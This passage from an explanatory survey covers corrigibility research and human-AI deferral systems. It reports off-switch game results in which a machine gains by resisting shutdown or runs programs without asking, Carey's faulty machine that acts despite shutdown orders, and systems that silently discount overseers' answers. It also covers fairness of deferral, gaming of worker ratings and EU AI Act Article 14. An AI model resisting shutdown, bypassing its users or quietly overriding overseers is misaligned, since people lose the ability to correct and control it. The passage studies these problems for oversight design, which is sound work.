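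Other premises matter too. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, extend the game to 100 rounds. A machine that proposes a harmful action and is told to shut down can gain by staying on, because its next proposal may be better. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" removes this incentive. Asking also takes the person's time, so a robot that asked before picking up each mug would be practically useless.

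An assistant following the best policy can bypass even a person who never makes a mistake. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant with a program for deleting files. Only the user knows whether their operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which system the program suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

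| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should allow the program only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average rises to 1.75. But if it can tell the user which program it has, the user can make every decision and the average is 2, so sharing the information is better here than overriding the user. Garber and colleagues also show, however, that limited communication can make the best policy defer less.

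The machines in these examples calculate correctly, but Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers one with a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its goal. In half of the faulty cases, it takes an action with a value of -50, even if the person orders it to shut down. This 5% risk lowers the expected value by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the person cannot expect a positive result whatever they order. If designers hard-code the machine to obey every shutdown order without estimating anything, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. This safeguard fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the order works.

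*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a broader version, in which deference is a separate goal that takes strict priority over the task. This priority makes most sense where stopping is safe. A car loses only a minute by waiting for a school bus, but it may cause a crash if it obeys a mistaken order to stop on a motorway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the required shutdown behaviour relative to particular circumstances.

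### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A system may wrongly overrule some groups of people more often than others because it has fewer records of their work. Suppose a hospital's system ignores anyone whose measured accuracy is below 80%, and every staff member's true accuracy is 90%. About 7% of new or part-time staff with ten checked answers each will fall below the threshold by chance, compared with fewer than 0.1% of staff with 100 checked answers. The hospital could start everyone at the staff average, as if they already had 20 checked answers with 18 correct. A score of seven out of ten would then count as 83%. This protects newcomers from bad luck but delays the detection of those who are unreliable.

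More records do not help if the records are biased. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) analyses systems in which the experts who decide cases also supply the labels for training. Suppose 70% of the experts are biased against one group of cases and 30% against another. If the system starts by trusting all experts equally and selects one for each case, its accuracy differs by 20 percentage points between the groups. The paper proves that training on these labels does not reduce the gap on average. Labels from fair experts improve the system, but labels from biased experts make it worse and count against any fair expert who disagrees. A related proof suggests a remedy of using prior information about the experts to give accurate ones more than half of the starting weight for each group.

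Agreement among experts does not protect against a bias they all share. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a method that learns from cases on which experts consistently agree. In one simulation, all the experts screened out 80% of the women who should have received priority. In another, they screened out every woman. The researchers included a setting in which the method was bound to fail to show that users need to check its assumptions.

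These are proofs and simulations, so they do not show how large the problem is in practice. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), benchmarks in medical imaging cover either fairness or collaboration with people, but not both. A hospital could start measuring the problem by counting the correct human answers its system overrules, separately for each group of staff and patients. The choice of who decides can also affect people unequally. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that the pattern of deferrals in a loan system could reveal applicants' demographic information.

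### Records of each worker's mistakes

To estimate reliability, a system usually needs a record of each person's mistakes, and to track drift it also needs to know when or in what order they happened. A manager could use the same record to discipline staff. Mou and colleagues warn of this risk in their study of drift and recommend using the records only for the deferral decision. They also warn that when a system lowers its estimate of a person's reliability and takes over more cases, human oversight shrinks just when the model may be wrong. They therefore want experts to remain able to override the system.

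Such records can also make a person's work look worse than it is. The person described earlier is right on 88% of clear images and 56% of blurred ones, or 80% overall. If a deferral system sends them only the blurred images, their recorded accuracy drops to 56%, although their skill has not changed. A manager who compared them with a colleague who still read every image would punish them for receiving the hardest work.

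People who know that a system rates them may change how they answer. If the system gives confident answers more weight, someone who wants influence can claim to be 99% sure of everything. If managers punish confident mistakes, the same person may claim to be unsure. A scoring rule can reward honesty, for example by setting the penalty to the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, scored as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A person who is 70% sure then expects a penalty of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.29 if they report 99%. This works only if they care more about the penalty than about getting their way.

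Workers can game other signals just as easily. They could answer faster if the system treats speed as a sign of certainty, or take more care over cases they recognise as tests. If disagreeing with the model lowers their rating, the easiest strategy is to copy the model, which makes their answers useless for catching its errors. Someone who discovers that the system often ignores them may also stop trying, and their accuracy then falls to match the low estimate. These predictions are based on workers' incentives. The laboratory experiments described earlier provide little evidence of how employees would respond, because the participants' jobs were not at stake.

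### What European law allows

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act resembles Carey's hard-coded shutdown because it requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to disregard or override its output. The combination rule would give a person such unlimited weight only if they were never wrong. The Act instead deals with unreliable overseers by requiring organisations to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

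The duty does not apply yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mainly provided more time.

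A reliability estimator may itself count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III, as published in 2024, includes systems that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. A program that uses radiologists' past mistakes to choose who reads a scan could fit that description.

Article 14 does not mention reliability estimates, so the table gives an interpretation that no court has tested.

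| Use of the estimate | Can the overseer's decision stand? | Compatible with Article 14? |
|---|---|---|
| A flag asks the overseer to check their answer | Yes | Yes |
| The system requests a second opinion | Yes, if the overseer can still act without waiting | Yes |
| The system weighs the overseer's answer openly, and they can reverse the result | Yes | Probably |
| The system silently gives the overseer's answer less weight | No | Hardly |

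A flag leaves the decision with the overseer, although they would learn to ignore it if false alarms were frequent. A request for a second opinion has a similar effect, but it must not block an urgent override. If a nurse wants to stop an infusion pump, the pump should stop first and the second opinion can follow.

Down-weighting an overseer's answer without telling them is the hardest to defend, because they may believe they have overridden the system when their answer has changed nothing. Weighting is easier to defend for people who contribute answers but do not oversee the system. For example, a hospital could weight several radiologists' answers by their track records and show the result to a senior doctor who can reject it. The doctor would still need to know about the weighting, because otherwise the joint answer could appear to have the radiologists' support when the system had discounted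 most of their answers.
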